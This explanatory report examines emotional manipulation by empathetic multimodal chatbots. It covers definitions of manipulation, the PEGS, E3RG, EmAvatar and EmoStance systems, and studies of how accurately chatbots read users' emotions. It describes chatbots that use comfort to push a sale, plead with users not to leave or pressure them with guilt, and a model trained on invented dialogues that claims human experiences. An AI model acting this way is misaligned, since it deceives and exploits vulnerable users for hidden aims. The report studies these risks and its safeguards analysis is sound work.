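# Emotional manipulation by empathetic multimodal chatbots: the risks and the safeguards

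## What is an empathetic multimodal chatbot, and when does its influence become manipulation?

An empathetic chatbot is a conversational program that infers what its user feels and replies in a way that shows understanding. A multimodal chatbot takes in or produces more than one kind of signal, such as text, images, speech and video. A program that is both can pick up sadness in a typed message or a tone of voice and answer with a kind sentence, a picture, a softer voice or an animated face. Companies sell some of these programs, called companion apps, as friends, partners or confidants. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT have many of the same abilities, although people use them mostly for searching and work.

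Suppose a student types that she has failed an exam and feels awful. The chatbot replies that this sounds hard and sends a sticker, a small, usually cartoon-like picture that expresses a feeling or reaction. This one shows a bear with its arms open for a hug. She feels a little better and puts the phone away.

In another version the conversation goes on. A few messages later the chatbot mentions that the bear belongs to a paid set, that the set has a hug for every bad day, and that tonight seems like a night for one. The picture is identical in both versions, but in the second the chatbot uses her relief to try to sell her the set. Money is only one possible aim. Some companion apps respond to a user's goodbye by appealing to them to stay. The makers of one sticker-generating chatbot have warned that such a system could manipulate people.

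### Recognising a feeling without having one

Three kinds of program can produce the bear. A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Developers train it on examples that people have already labelled, here messages marked as sad, angry or cheerful, and it then scores each new message on every label. A language model predicts what text is likely to come next in the conversation. Developers train it on very large collections of writing and then adjust it so that people rate its replies more highly, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An image generator turns a description into a picture, often by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps until an image that fits the description remains.

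In the student's case, the classifier gives "sad" a high score, the language model writes the sympathetic sentence and a short description of a bear offering a hug, and the image generator draws the bear. (A language model can also do the classifier's job.) The program doesn't need to feel anything to do this, and "empathetic" describes only how its replies come across. Emotional mirroring, which means replying with an emotion that matches the one the user has just expressed, doesn't require feeling either. A weeping bear would mirror the student's sadness, whereas the hugging bear offers comfort.

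Users do not always distinguish between AI that cares about them and AI that makes them feel cared for. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 36% of Americans who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes agreed that AI cares about their well-being. One respondent drew the distinction, writing that AI does not care about its user but is "good at making me feel like it does".

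### From ELIZA to companion apps

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and some users reported feeling understood. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that ELIZA's scripted patterns made its limits easy to detect. The limits of language models are harder to detect because these models can sustain long, open-ended conversations that adapt to what a user has said before. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI now use language models.

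Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a Pew Research Center chart from the same survey, puts use for companionship at 4%. The Elon University survey, run in May, put the figure at 27% of adult internet users, but it included people who used a chatbot for amusement, as two-thirds of the group had. Only a fifth of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's figure.

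The UK also has more occasional users than regular ones. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion. Those who had were lonelier than those who had not, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to use AI this way or using it made them lonelier.

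Most people who confide in a chatbot do so outside companion apps. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), 31% of regular users sought personal and emotional support from language models, while only a small minority talked to the characters on companion apps and websites. A safeguard that covers only companion apps would miss most of the people who confide in a chatbot.

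### Persuasion and manipulation

Any chatbot that comforts people influences them, so influence alone is not grounds for objection. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Rational persuasion has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. If the chatbot told the student the price of the sticker set and the number of pictures in it, she could weigh the offer and decline. The hug gives her no information to weigh and makes no claim that could be false, but it may make refusing feel ungrateful.

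Even when a chatbot makes factual claims, checking them would not help much to identify manipulation, because true claims can manipulate too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who deliberately keeps a traveller off a plane by talking about real, recent crashes. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

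An appeal to feeling is not manipulative in itself. Most smokers learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, yet Carroll and colleagues doubt that such pictures clearly count as manipulation. Real conversations also mix legitimate influence and manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Researchers still disagree about where legitimate influence ends, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

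One way to distinguish manipulation from other influence is to ask whose purposes it serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which deals with robots that adapt to their users, argues that the wrong lies in replacing the user's own considered interests with the aims of the system or its designer. An evaluator therefore has to compare the influence with what the user wanted, since detecting it reveals little by itself. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also distinguishes stated aims, such as helping or informing, from hidden ones, such as selling an upgrade or keeping a customer. The second version of the bear closely fits the description of a hidden aim, because the student came for comfort and the program steered her towards a purchase.

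### Four marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues considered a harder case, in which an AI system manipulates people although its designers never meant it to. They split manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm rather than proposing a single definition, and examined what each would contribute to a definition and how to measure it.

A system has an **incentive** for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. A researcher can look for one by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether any path from the system's action to its reward runs through the person's state of mind. The sales bear has such a path because the hug lifts the student's mood, the better mood makes a purchase more likely, and the purchase counts as reward. But a chatbot that developers train only on user ratings has one too, since a comforted student gives a higher rating,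 so this test doesn't distinguish the innocent bear from the commercial one.

A system that optimises the whole conversation, rather than each reply on its own, has an incentive to offer a hug that furthers its objective only ten messages later. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that longer horizons give more opportunities for manipulation.

**Intent.** A system may not act on an incentive, for instance because training was too short for the system to discover it. Carroll and colleagues therefore ask whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say this implies nothing about an inner life and does not excuse the designers. In one account they discuss, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

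Foresight is difficult to establish in a language model because auditors can't directly read its picture of the world. A more practical test is to change the consequences of a behavior and see whether the model adapts. For example, developers could remove the link between hugs and sales in training and check whether the chatbot stops giving hugs before a sales pitch. If it does, the purpose of the hugs was to increase sales. However, there is no agreed threshold for such a test.

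**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The student can see the bear and the price, but not that the program sends hugs to sad users because hugs tend to precede sales. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. On their account, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not.

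They also admit that it is unclear which kind of ignorance makes influence covert. People may not know how the system chooses its replies, how developers trained it, or even that a system is operating. On the strictest reading, nearly every chatbot acts covertly, because even its designers do not fully understand it. Asking users does not resolve this, because a question about hidden influence may prompt them to say they noticed some.

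**Harm.** Carroll and colleagues consider a counterfactual definition, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The student may have paid a few dollars for pictures that she likes, which makes harm hard to show. The answer also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is her state before the conversation, and any large change from it counts as harm, then cheering her up was harmful. If the baseline is how she would have felt with no chatbot, someone has to guess whether she would have rung a friend or lain awake. Some researchers avoid the problem by classing all intentional influence as manipulation. The empathetic chatbot would then be manipulative by definition, and so would a tutoring program that picks exercises so that pupils learn more.

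Small changes to the story pull the four marks apart:

| What happens | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hug and nothing more, from a chatbot trained on user ratings | Yes | Possibly | Slight | None apparent |
| A hug that the system has learned to use as the opening of a sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the buyer |
| The same hug and pitch, imitated from sales talk in the training text, with no reward for sales | No | No | Yes | Depends on the buyer |
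| A hug with a notice that it is part of a sales offer, which the user has agreed to see | Yes | Yes | Little | Depends on the buyer |

A manipulative pitch is hard to judge when the chatbot is imitating its training data. Novels and web pages contain plenty of manipulation, and a language model can reproduce it without any planning and without anyone at the company having asked for it. Training on human approval can have a similar result. Carroll and colleagues remark that chatbots trained this way could use emojis to appeal to emotions manipulatively. Stickers, which are larger and more expressive, could be used in the same way. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the general problem of how to evaluate influence when no identifiable human intention accounts for it.

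*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) defends keeping intent in the definition as a way to separate accidents from a systematic pattern. Without it, a single unlucky reply could make a chatbot a manipulator. But a pitch that the model has merely copied can recur in thousands of conversations, and the student who receives it cannot tell it from a planned one. For protecting users, the pattern seems to matter more than its origin. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in conversations with language models, instead requires influence to be strategic as well as covert. It cites Carroll and colleagues for this definition, although they had left open whether the influence must be strategic.

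### Pressure in plain sight

Manipulation is not always covert. The tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* include nagging, and making it clear to a friend that one will sulk or withdraw the friendship if she chooses wrongly. The target of such tactics usually knows what is going on. Suppose the student declines the sticker set and the chatbot sends the same bear in tears. She can see what the picture is for. By the reasoning of Carroll and colleagues, this would be coercion, but the definition of coercion they cite requires that the target have only one acceptable option left. The student can still say no, although doing so is less pleasant.

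Philosophers have looked for a replacement. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. This account handles more of the human cases, but *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects it. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can easily establish what a program "thinks" the norms of emotion are.

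A workable definition for chatbots has to cover both the weeping bear and the secretly commercial one. Emotional manipulation can be defined as covert or pressuring influence that works through a person's feelings and serves an aim the person has not accepted. Influence can meet this definition even if no designer intended it and no one can prove a loss. The definition's weak point is the word "accepted", because a ticked box in the terms of service is poor evidence that a sad person has agreed to the chatbot's aim.

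Emotional overreliance is a different problem from manipulation. Nguyen and colleagues use the term for reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that has become increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. They stress that attachment to a chatbot is not a problem in itself. The student might come to depend on the bear every night without anyone trying to steer her. A chatbot might also pressure her into one purchase even if she never uses it again.

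## How does a chatbot turn a user's feeling into a sticker, a voice or a face?

The student's hugging bear has a close counterpart in PEGS (Perceive and Generate Stickers), a real research chatbot that accepts text and stickers and replies with both. *StickerConv* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) shows it reassuring a sad user with a picture of a hug. PEGS uses a far weaker language model than those of 2026, but it is a good place to start because its developers documented every stage, from inventing the training conversations to drawing the picture.

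### Training on invented conversations

PEGS had to learn from conversations in which someone answers a feeling with both words and a fitting sticker. Real chats raise privacy problems, and paying people to write thousands of conversations is expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated the conversations with their program Agent4SC, in which ChatGPT-3.5 plays both a user with something on their mind and a sympathetic listener.

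Each simulated user follows a profile with a personality and a situation. The researchers wrote some profiles by hand and had ChatGPT-3.5 expand the set to 2,000. In one profile, a hot-tempered person with a strong sense of justice is squeezing into a packed subway train when a stranger barges into them without apologising.

The stickers came from an existing collection of 30,739, each with one of seven emotion labels. Many did not suit casual conversation, and a label such as "sadness" is little help in deciding when to send one. A model that can interpret images filtered the collection down to 10,648 stickers and answered five questions about each, including what it shows, what feeling it conveys and whether it is a joke. ChatGPT-3.5 condensed the answers into a description, an account of the emotion and advice on when to use the sticker. Because people usually pick from a small personal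 set, the researchers then split the stickers into 100 collections of about 106 each.

The simulated passenger first decides, from the conversation so far, whether to use a sticker. If so, the language model describes the feeling that the sticker should express, such as frustration with a rude stranger. A search program compares this description with the notes on every sticker in the passenger's collection and returns the ten closest matches. It compares them using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The language model then reads the notes on the ten candidates and chooses one, without using the pictures.

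Another program supervises the conversation. Every two turns, it checks that the stickers fit what the speakers are saying. It also limits overuse and ends the exchange after at most six turns. This process produced 12,931 dialogues with 67,505 sticker uses, or about five per dialogue. Generating the dialogues cost $438.53, roughly three cents each. At that price, almost any company could produce its own set. Whoever writes the profiles and instructions decides how a chatbot learns to respond to a sad user.

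The simulated users mostly chose stickers with negative emotions, while the listener mostly sent neutral and positive ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of the listener's supportive role. But ChatGPT-3.5 played both parts, so the difference shows how the model imitates a comforting conversation. It is not evidence of how people comfort each other or of which stickers help.

Unfortunately, the dialogues also include human experiences that the model invented. In one published example, a user on a beach holiday asks about the listener's own favourite moment. The listener replies that it came across some children while walking along the shore and spent hours building sandcastles with them. The model had been instructed to chat "as humans do". After training on these dialogues, one of the comparison systems told a user that it hadn't been to the beach in a while.

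### From a message to a picture

Suppose the student types that she has failed her exam and adds a sticker of a crying cat. A network called an image encoder converts the sticker into numbers. A smaller network condenses these into a few vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and a final layer converts the vectors into the format that the language model, Vicuna-7B, uses for words. The model can then process her sentence and the sticker as a single sequence.

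Vicuna writes its reply by predicting one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Zhang and colleagues added special image tokens to its vocabulary, so the model predicts whether to send a picture in the same way it predicts the next word. If it produces these tokens after its sentence of sympathy, the program hides them from the student and prepares a sticker.

Each image token has an internal vector that reflects the conversation so far, and another network turns these vectors into a request for a sticker. PEGS has three versions. PEGS-Ret searches a collection for the sticker closest to the request. PEGS-Gen passes the request to an image generator, which draws a new sticker. PEGS-RAG retrieves existing stickers to help the generator.

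PEGS-Gen uses vectors for every step between the student's message and the picture, without writing out a description of the bear. No version of PEGS has a separate step that names her emotion. An observer can see that she wrote something sad and received a picture of a hug, but there is no written record of why.

General image generators are poor at making stickers, so the researchers started with a version of Stable Diffusion that others had already trained on cute cartoons. This model focused on bodies and costumes, and instructions about emotion had little effect on its images, so they trained it further on stickers paired with emotional descriptions before connecting it to the language model.

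### What PEGS learns to get right

Training adjusts the model to reduce three penalties, called losses. One of them concerns the words and the image tokens:

Text loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | everything before wₜ)

Here wₜ is the token that comes next in the training dialogue, and p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.7 if p is 0.5 and about 3 if p is 0.05. The model reduces this loss by imitating the simulated listener, including when it sends stickers.

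A contrastive loss trains retrieval by rewarding the model for telling the right sticker apart from the wrong ones. In its standard form it is:

Retrieval loss = −log [ exp(s(r, v⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(r, vⱼ)/τ) ]

The vector r is what the model produces to retrieve a sticker, v⁺ is the embedding of the sticker the listener sent, and the sum runs over that sticker and a batch of others. The function s measures how similar two vectors are, and τ sets how sharply the formula distinguishes between similar scores. The loss is small when r is much closer to the embedding of the hugging bear than to those of the dancing frog or the birthday cake.

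The remaining loss trains generation:

Generation loss = ‖g − c‖²

In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder normally converts the written prompt into numbers. The encoder produces the vector c from the correct sticker's caption and emotion, for example a bear with open arms and a feeling of comfort. PEGS produces the vector g from its image tokens. The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors, so PEGS learns to give the generator the same numbers that a good written prompt would. The total training loss is the sum of the three losses, weighted equally.

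All three losses compare the model's output with a stored dialogue, and none depends on whether a real person felt better, kept talking or bought anything. By Carroll and colleagues' test, PEGS therefore has no incentive to manipulate, although it could still copy manipulative replies from its training dialogues. Further training with a reward for longer conversations would create such an incentive, even if the rest of the system stayed the same.

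### How well the stickers worked, and who decided

Zhang and colleagues compared PEGS with two language models, Vicuna and ChatGLM3, which they had trained to send text prompts to an image generator. A language model scored the replies for empathy from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged five scores for each. Five graduate students in computer science, all specialists in emotional reasoning or empathetic dialogue, also rated replies in 100 conversations without knowing which system had written them.

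| System | Replies with a sticker | Empathy of text and sticker together, scored by a language model | Sticker's contribution to empathy, scored by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with an image tool | 14% | 3.80 | 3.78 |
| ChatGLM3 with an image tool | 91% | 3.76 | 3.24 |
| PEGS-Ret (retrieves) | 85% | 4.04 | 4.17 |
| PEGS-RAG (retrieves, then generates) | 85% | 4.08 | 2.92 |
| PEGS-Gen (generates) | 81% | 4.35 | 4.19 |

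The paper's main evidence that generated stickers make replies more empathetic is that a language model scored PEGS-Gen at 4.353 and the models that used tools at about 3.8. When the same language model judged only the text, it gave PEGS-Gen 3.768, slightly less than Vicuna with its tool, so the advantage came from the sticker. The students, however, also rated PEGS-Gen's text highest.

However, the language model that judged the replies received a description and an emotion label for each sticker instead of the image. Its instructions also reserved the top score for replies in which the sticker "plays a crucial role", so the scale favoured replies with well-labelled stickers.

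The results for PEGS-RAG suggest that this mattered. The language model placed it second of the five systems, while the students placed its stickers last and gave them 3.37 out of 5 for picture quality, against 4.53 for PEGS-Gen. A badly drawn sticker can still have a touching description. The students' scores for the sticker's effect on empathy were nearly identical for PEGS-Ret and PEGS-Gen, which gives little reason to think that drawing a new sticker comforts people better than finding a good existing one.

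The table also shows how often PEGS sends stickers. Zhang and colleagues put the simulated listener's rate at 42% in the published paper and 60% in an earlier preprint. All three versions of PEGS sent stickers more often than either rate, and the researchers call their frequency abnormal.

The students rated how empathetic a reply looked, but none of the judges was the person the chatbot was comforting. Nobody measured whether a sticker changed a user's mood or behaviour. The researchers warned that PEGS could manipulate emotions and added a filter for explicit content, both as precautions against a possible effect they had not observed.

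### Adding a voice and a face

A chatbot that uses speech and video has to keep its words, voice and face consistent. A kind sentence does not sound kind in a bored voice, and a smile at the wrong moment can make it seem even less kind. Researchers working on this problem mostly use AvaMERG, a collection of 33,048 dialogues with text, speech and a talking avatar for every line.

In *E3RG*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a system for this task by connecting existing models without further training. Suppose the student now talks to it through her webcam. A multimodal language model receives her words, voice and face, with an instruction to choose one word for her emotion from a list. Given a second instruction, the same model writes a reply that shows concern and responds to her emotional state. The program then looks up the avatar's age, gender and vocal timbre, and samples of its earlier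 speech and video, to keep its voice and appearance the same throughout the conversation.

The emotion word then determines how the voice sounds and how the face looks. OpenVoice, a speech program, offers eight styles: friendly, cheerful, excited, sad, angry, terrified, shouting and whispering. DICE-Talk, which animates a portrait to match a recording, offers angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad, surprised and neutral faces. The language model may use a more specific word than either program accepts, so E3RG first maps it to the nearest available category with an emotion wheel, a chart that places related emotions side by side.

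This design represents the system's reading of the user as a single word, which makes that reading much easier to inspect than in PEGS. The word also controls the avatar's voice and face, even though it describes the user's emotion. If the system applied the word literally, an angry user would get a reply with calm words and an angry face.

In its best configuration, E3RG named the emotion correctly 76.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the best text-only model, so audio and video added little. People who rated the videos gave E3RG an average of 4.03 out of 5, ahead of two competing teams at 3.83 and 3.40. It led on emotional expressiveness and on agreement between words, voice and face, but the second-place team produced more natural videos. Lin and colleagues also report a score of 0.990 for the variety of words in the replies, but this doesn't measure empathy.

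E3RG uses whatever single emotion the language model outputs. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EmAvatar*, argue that this fails when a person's words, voice and face conflict, as when someone says "Great, another meeting" in an irritated voice. EmAvatar therefore predicts the emotion separately from the text, the voice, the face and all three together. If the four predictions agree, it moves on. If they conflict, a language model writes a question about the disagreement, such as whether the face suggests fear or anger, and a multimodal model re-examines the recording to answer it. After two rounds, the multimodal model weighs the answers and chooses one emotion.

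In one test case, a user talked about the past with regret. The text and voice programs classified the emotion as "sad", but the face program classified it as "disgusted". A second check of the video showed that the expression fitted sadness, so the system dropped the "disgusted" label.

EmAvatar also writes an instruction for how the voice should deliver the reply, such as in a soothing, slow-paced tone. A language model then scores this script, the reply and instruction together, for coherence, empathy, feasibility and agreement between words and delivery. Any score below 4 out of 5 triggers a revision. When one user was furious about a colleague's dishonesty, the first draft called it "just a setback". The revision told the user that the anger was valid and replaced a generic gentle tone with an empathetic one.

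The stage directions separate the avatar's tone of voice from the user's emotion. But EmAvatar still animates the face with DICE-Talk, guided by the user's emotion, so part of the oddity in E3RG remains.

Chen and colleagues report that EmAvatar identified 70.87% of emotions correctly, compared with 66.97% for the multimodal model on its own. Accuracy was 57.71% from text alone, 46.56% from the voice and 45.08% from the face. Listeners rated EmAvatar's speech 4.65 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.55 for E3RG and 4.21 for EmAvatar without stage directions. EmAvatar's lips also matched its speech better than E3RG's did. Three people compared EmAvatar's videos from 50 dialogues with those from Sonic, another program for talking faces. They preferred EmAvatar for empathy in 68.66% of comparisons of the voice and 65.33% of comparisons of the video.

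These figures don't show that E3RG reads emotions better than EmAvatar, because the two teams cannot have measured accuracy in the same way. Both teams also tested a model called Ola-7B on AvaMERG, and it scored about 76% in the E3RG paper but about 50% in the EmAvatar paper. The teams also disagree about who won the 2025 competition that E3RG entered. Lin and colleagues claim first place for E3RG, while Chen and colleagues name as champion a team that is last of three in the E3RG paper's own table.

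EmAvatar takes about 107 seconds to produce one reply, including 62 seconds for the video, which is too slow for natural conversation. As with PEGS, the judges watched finished clips, so the results show that a voice or face seemed empathetic to onlookers, but not that it comforted or influenced the person it addressed.

### Choosing how to respond before choosing the words

A chatbot that knows the student is sad still has to choose how to answer her. A friend might reassure her, ask what happened, share her disappointment or gently suggest a plan. *EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, 2026) presents a system that makes this choice before it writes the reply. The paper calls the choice the reply's affective orientation or, more loosely, the listener's stance. The system produces only text, but a stance could just as well guide a sticker or a tone of voice.

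The training signal comes from emoji. Several language models voted on which emoji suited each line in 76,489 message-reply pairs, with a confidence score for each vote. Jin and colleagues kept the full distribution of votes because disagreement can be informative. For example, a line may be both sympathetic and encouraging. They then grouped emoji that people and models use similarly into overlapping regions, which they deliberately left unnamed.

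In an invented example, a reply's emoji votes are 0.6 for a hug, 0.3 for a heart and 0.1 for a flexed arm. The hug belongs 90% to one region and 10% to another, the heart 80% and 20%, and the flexed arm 10% and 90%. The reply's share in the first region, dominated by hugs and hearts, is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.79, and its share in the second is 0.21. In the paper's notation this is q^Z = q^E A, where q^E holds the emoji votes and the table A gives each emoji's share in each region.

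In use, EmoStance predicts the mixture for the next reply without any emoji as input. It bases the prediction on the conversation and on common patterns, such as reassurance after an anxious message or congratulations after good news. It then converts the mixture into vectors and places them before the text given to Mistral-7B, an ordinary language model that stays unchanged. The vectors have the same format as words but don't correspond to any actual words. As an optional last step, the system writes four replies and keeps the one whose stance is closest to the prediction, which raises the time per reply from about 0.3 to 1.3 seconds.

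Twenty people compared EmoStance's replies with those of seven other systems. They preferred EmoStance in 62.2% of 635 judgments, excluding ties and cases where neither reply was good. Its advantage was clearest in fitting the specific situation (75.9%) and making the speaker seem heard (73.5%). The result for emotional appropriateness, arguably the quality that a stance-choosing system should improve most, was 56.0% and statistically inconclusive.

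The overall figure combines very different results against different opponents. After correction for multiple comparisons, EmoStance clearly beat only two, both specialised empathy systems that the researchers had rebuilt on Mistral-7B. It won 54.4% of the time against plain Mistral-7B, which is compatible with no difference, and it lost more often than it won against Sibyl, a system that adds common-sense predictions about what may happen next. The stance signal does have a strong effect within EmoStance, as judges preferred the full system to a version without the signal in 85.7% of comparisons. Stance control therefore clearly changes what the model writes, but there is little evidence that it makes a capable model more empathetic.

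Jin and colleagues controlled the stance of a reply with vectors instead of written instructions such as "respond supportively" because a mixture of stances is hard to put into a short phrase. They warn that stance control could be used to persuade users, make them dependent or manipulate their emotions, and they recommend telling users when inferred feelings may be guiding a reply. They acknowledge that they tested isolated replies rather than live conversations.

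That choice makes EmoStance harder to audit. Its directions are numbers in regions that nobody has named, so an auditor would have to infer the stance from the replies. An auditor of EmAvatar can read its direction to use a soothing tone, and could just as easily read a direction to sound hurt when a user says goodbye, if it had one.

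## How accurately do chatbots read emotions, and do they mirror them?

An empathetic reply depends on reading the user's emotions correctly, because a hug that suits a sad student might annoy a furious one. Researchers check a program's readings either against labels that outsiders give to a person's words, voice or face, or by asking the person. Most large datasets contain only outsiders' labels, so most published accuracy figures measure how often a program agrees with outsiders.

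### Why a person's own report is harder to match

A student talking about an exam knows what she left out, how much the exam mattered to her and whether "I'm fine" was true. Other people and programs have to judge her emotions without knowing this. To measure how well they do, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to submit a total of 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions in each, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Strangers and language models then labelled the same posts. They were scored on F1, which reaches 1 only if a labeller finds all the writer's emotions and adds no others. Strangers of the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, less similar strangers scored 0.28, and language models from 2024 scored 0.40. The models read the writers' emotions better than the strangers did, though both scored low.

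Many studies replace emotion words with numerical scales. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three of these scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to activated, and dominance from feeling controlled to feeling in control. Panic before an exam and gloom after it both have low valence, but panic has much higher arousal.

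Outside listeners and speakers disagree most about arousal, or how activated the speaker feels. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on listeners' ratings of podcasts and tested them on recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. On a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, a model that analysed the voice scored 0.48 for arousal against outside listeners and 0.03 against the speakers. The listeners' own ratings, averaged over each monologue, scored 0.35 against the speakers' for valence but −0.18 for arousal, so a model that copied these listeners perfectly would still misjudge how activated the speakers felt.

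Valence estimates were much more accurate when the subject mattered to the speaker. A language model scored each monologue for personal significance and also estimated its valence. Its estimates reached 0.8 agreement with the speakers on the most significant monologues, but agreement was close to zero on the least significant. Because the same model did both tasks, the result needs an independent check. If this holds, chatbots read people best when people are confiding something important.

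### PAIR: two weeks of checking against users' own ratings

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, tested a chatbot against self-reports in daily life. They recruited 24 US adults who were not in psychological or psychiatric treatment, and 19 finished the 14-day study. These 13 women and 6 men, whose average age was 25, completed 1,093 sessions. They started more than half of the sessions themselves when something happened. The median session lasted under three minutes.

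In each session, the participant described an event by typing or speaking. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, reasoned about how the participant was likely to interpret the event and estimated valence, arousal and dominance. Meanwhile, the participant rated the same three qualities from 1 to 9 without seeing the estimates. PAIR then asked about the situation, acknowledged the feeling and suggested something to do, such as starting with the easiest part of a task. It delivered this through text, a synthetic voice, coloured light and a pulsing avatar. Afterwards, the participant and the system rated the participant's state again.

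PAIR also had more information about its users than a new chatbot would. It had an initial interview with each person, one event the person had already rated, and a running summary of recent days, including past errors and corrections.

| Quality | Average error, in points | Correlation with own rating | Correct half of the scale | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 1.20 | .68 | 78.0% | 52.4% |
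| Dominance | 1.30 | .54 | 71.5% | 50.1% |
| Arousal | 1.65 | .24 | 62.0% | 55.1% |

Suppose the student rates her valence at 3, clearly unpleasant. An error of 1.2 points would put the system's estimate at either 1.8, which suggests misery, or 4.2, which suggests a mildly bad afternoon. The system would detect that she feels bad but could misjudge how bad. If she had chosen 4, the same error could put the estimate at 5.2, just on the pleasant side of the midpoint. Because 1.2 is an average, the error in a single session can also be much larger. Errors of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 3.0 in four sessions would average 1.2.

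The errors for valence and arousal look fairly similar, but the correlations differ. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, is about 46% for valence and 6% for arousal. Both figures pool all the sessions, so they partly reflect how well PAIR distinguishes generally cheerful participants from others, as well as how well it detects changes in a person's mood.

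A simpler method, averaging dictionary scores for the words in each description, gave an average valence error of 1.68. Claude without the special reasoning steps reduced the error to 1.33, and the full system reduced it to 1.20. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a capable language model, which any company can rent.

PAIR produces multimodal output, but it reads emotion only from text. Participants spoke in 221 sessions, and a browser program transcribed their speech, so the model received no vocal cues such as a shaky voice or a long pause. Quan and colleagues link the poor arousal estimates to this missing vocal information. Eight participants said that PAIR misjudged the intensity of their feelings, and one of them began to soften her wording because PAIR took her emotions as "way too extreme".

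Tone of voice might not have solved the problem, however, because El-Tawil and colleagues' voice model had audio but still failed to match speakers' own arousal. Video may not be enough either. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), models given recordings of real parliamentary speeches matched human ratings of arousal less well than human ratings of sentiment.

### Feeling understood by a system that is wrong

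After each session, participants rated how well PAIR had understood them, and the average was 5.45 out of 7. These ratings had little correlation with the size of PAIR's errors. For valence, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.165 to 0.150, and the intervals for arousal and dominance also included zero.

Participants never saw the numbers, so they judged the chatbot by its conversation. Fourteen of them valued its follow-up and clarifying questions, and some said they felt understood when it acknowledged an emotion before giving advice. Their corrections often concerned facts, memories or the kind of help they wanted. A chatbot can handle all of these well and still misjudge valence by two points.

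A chatbot may only need to appear to understand people to influence them. A company that wanted the student to confide in its chatbot, or to buy the bear, might not need an accurate measure of her sadness, because a kind sentence and a good question could be enough. If so, a safeguard that limited only how precisely chatbots recognize emotions would leave much of their influence in place.

The study supports this only indirectly. PAIR was meant to help, and Quan and colleagues did not test whether it could steer anyone towards buying or disclosing something. Most understanding ratings were high, which leaves less variation for errors to explain. PAIR was also right about valence more often than not, so the results can't show how people would react to a chatbot that was usually wrong.

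Feeling understood was only weakly correlated with feeling better, measured as improvement in valence (r = .13). Average valence rose by about half a point per session, and by 1.34 points when it began at 4 or below. There was no comparison group, so the chatbot's replies may not have caused these gains. People who start a session at a low point often feel better a little later anyway, and writing a problem down may help even without a reply.

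### What benchmarks show about voices

Speech benchmarks mostly test whether a model's reading of an emotion matches listeners' judgments or a script. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) combines 35 collections of emotional speech, 28 of them acted. Their labels record the emotion the speaker was meant to express, the emotion listeners heard, or both.

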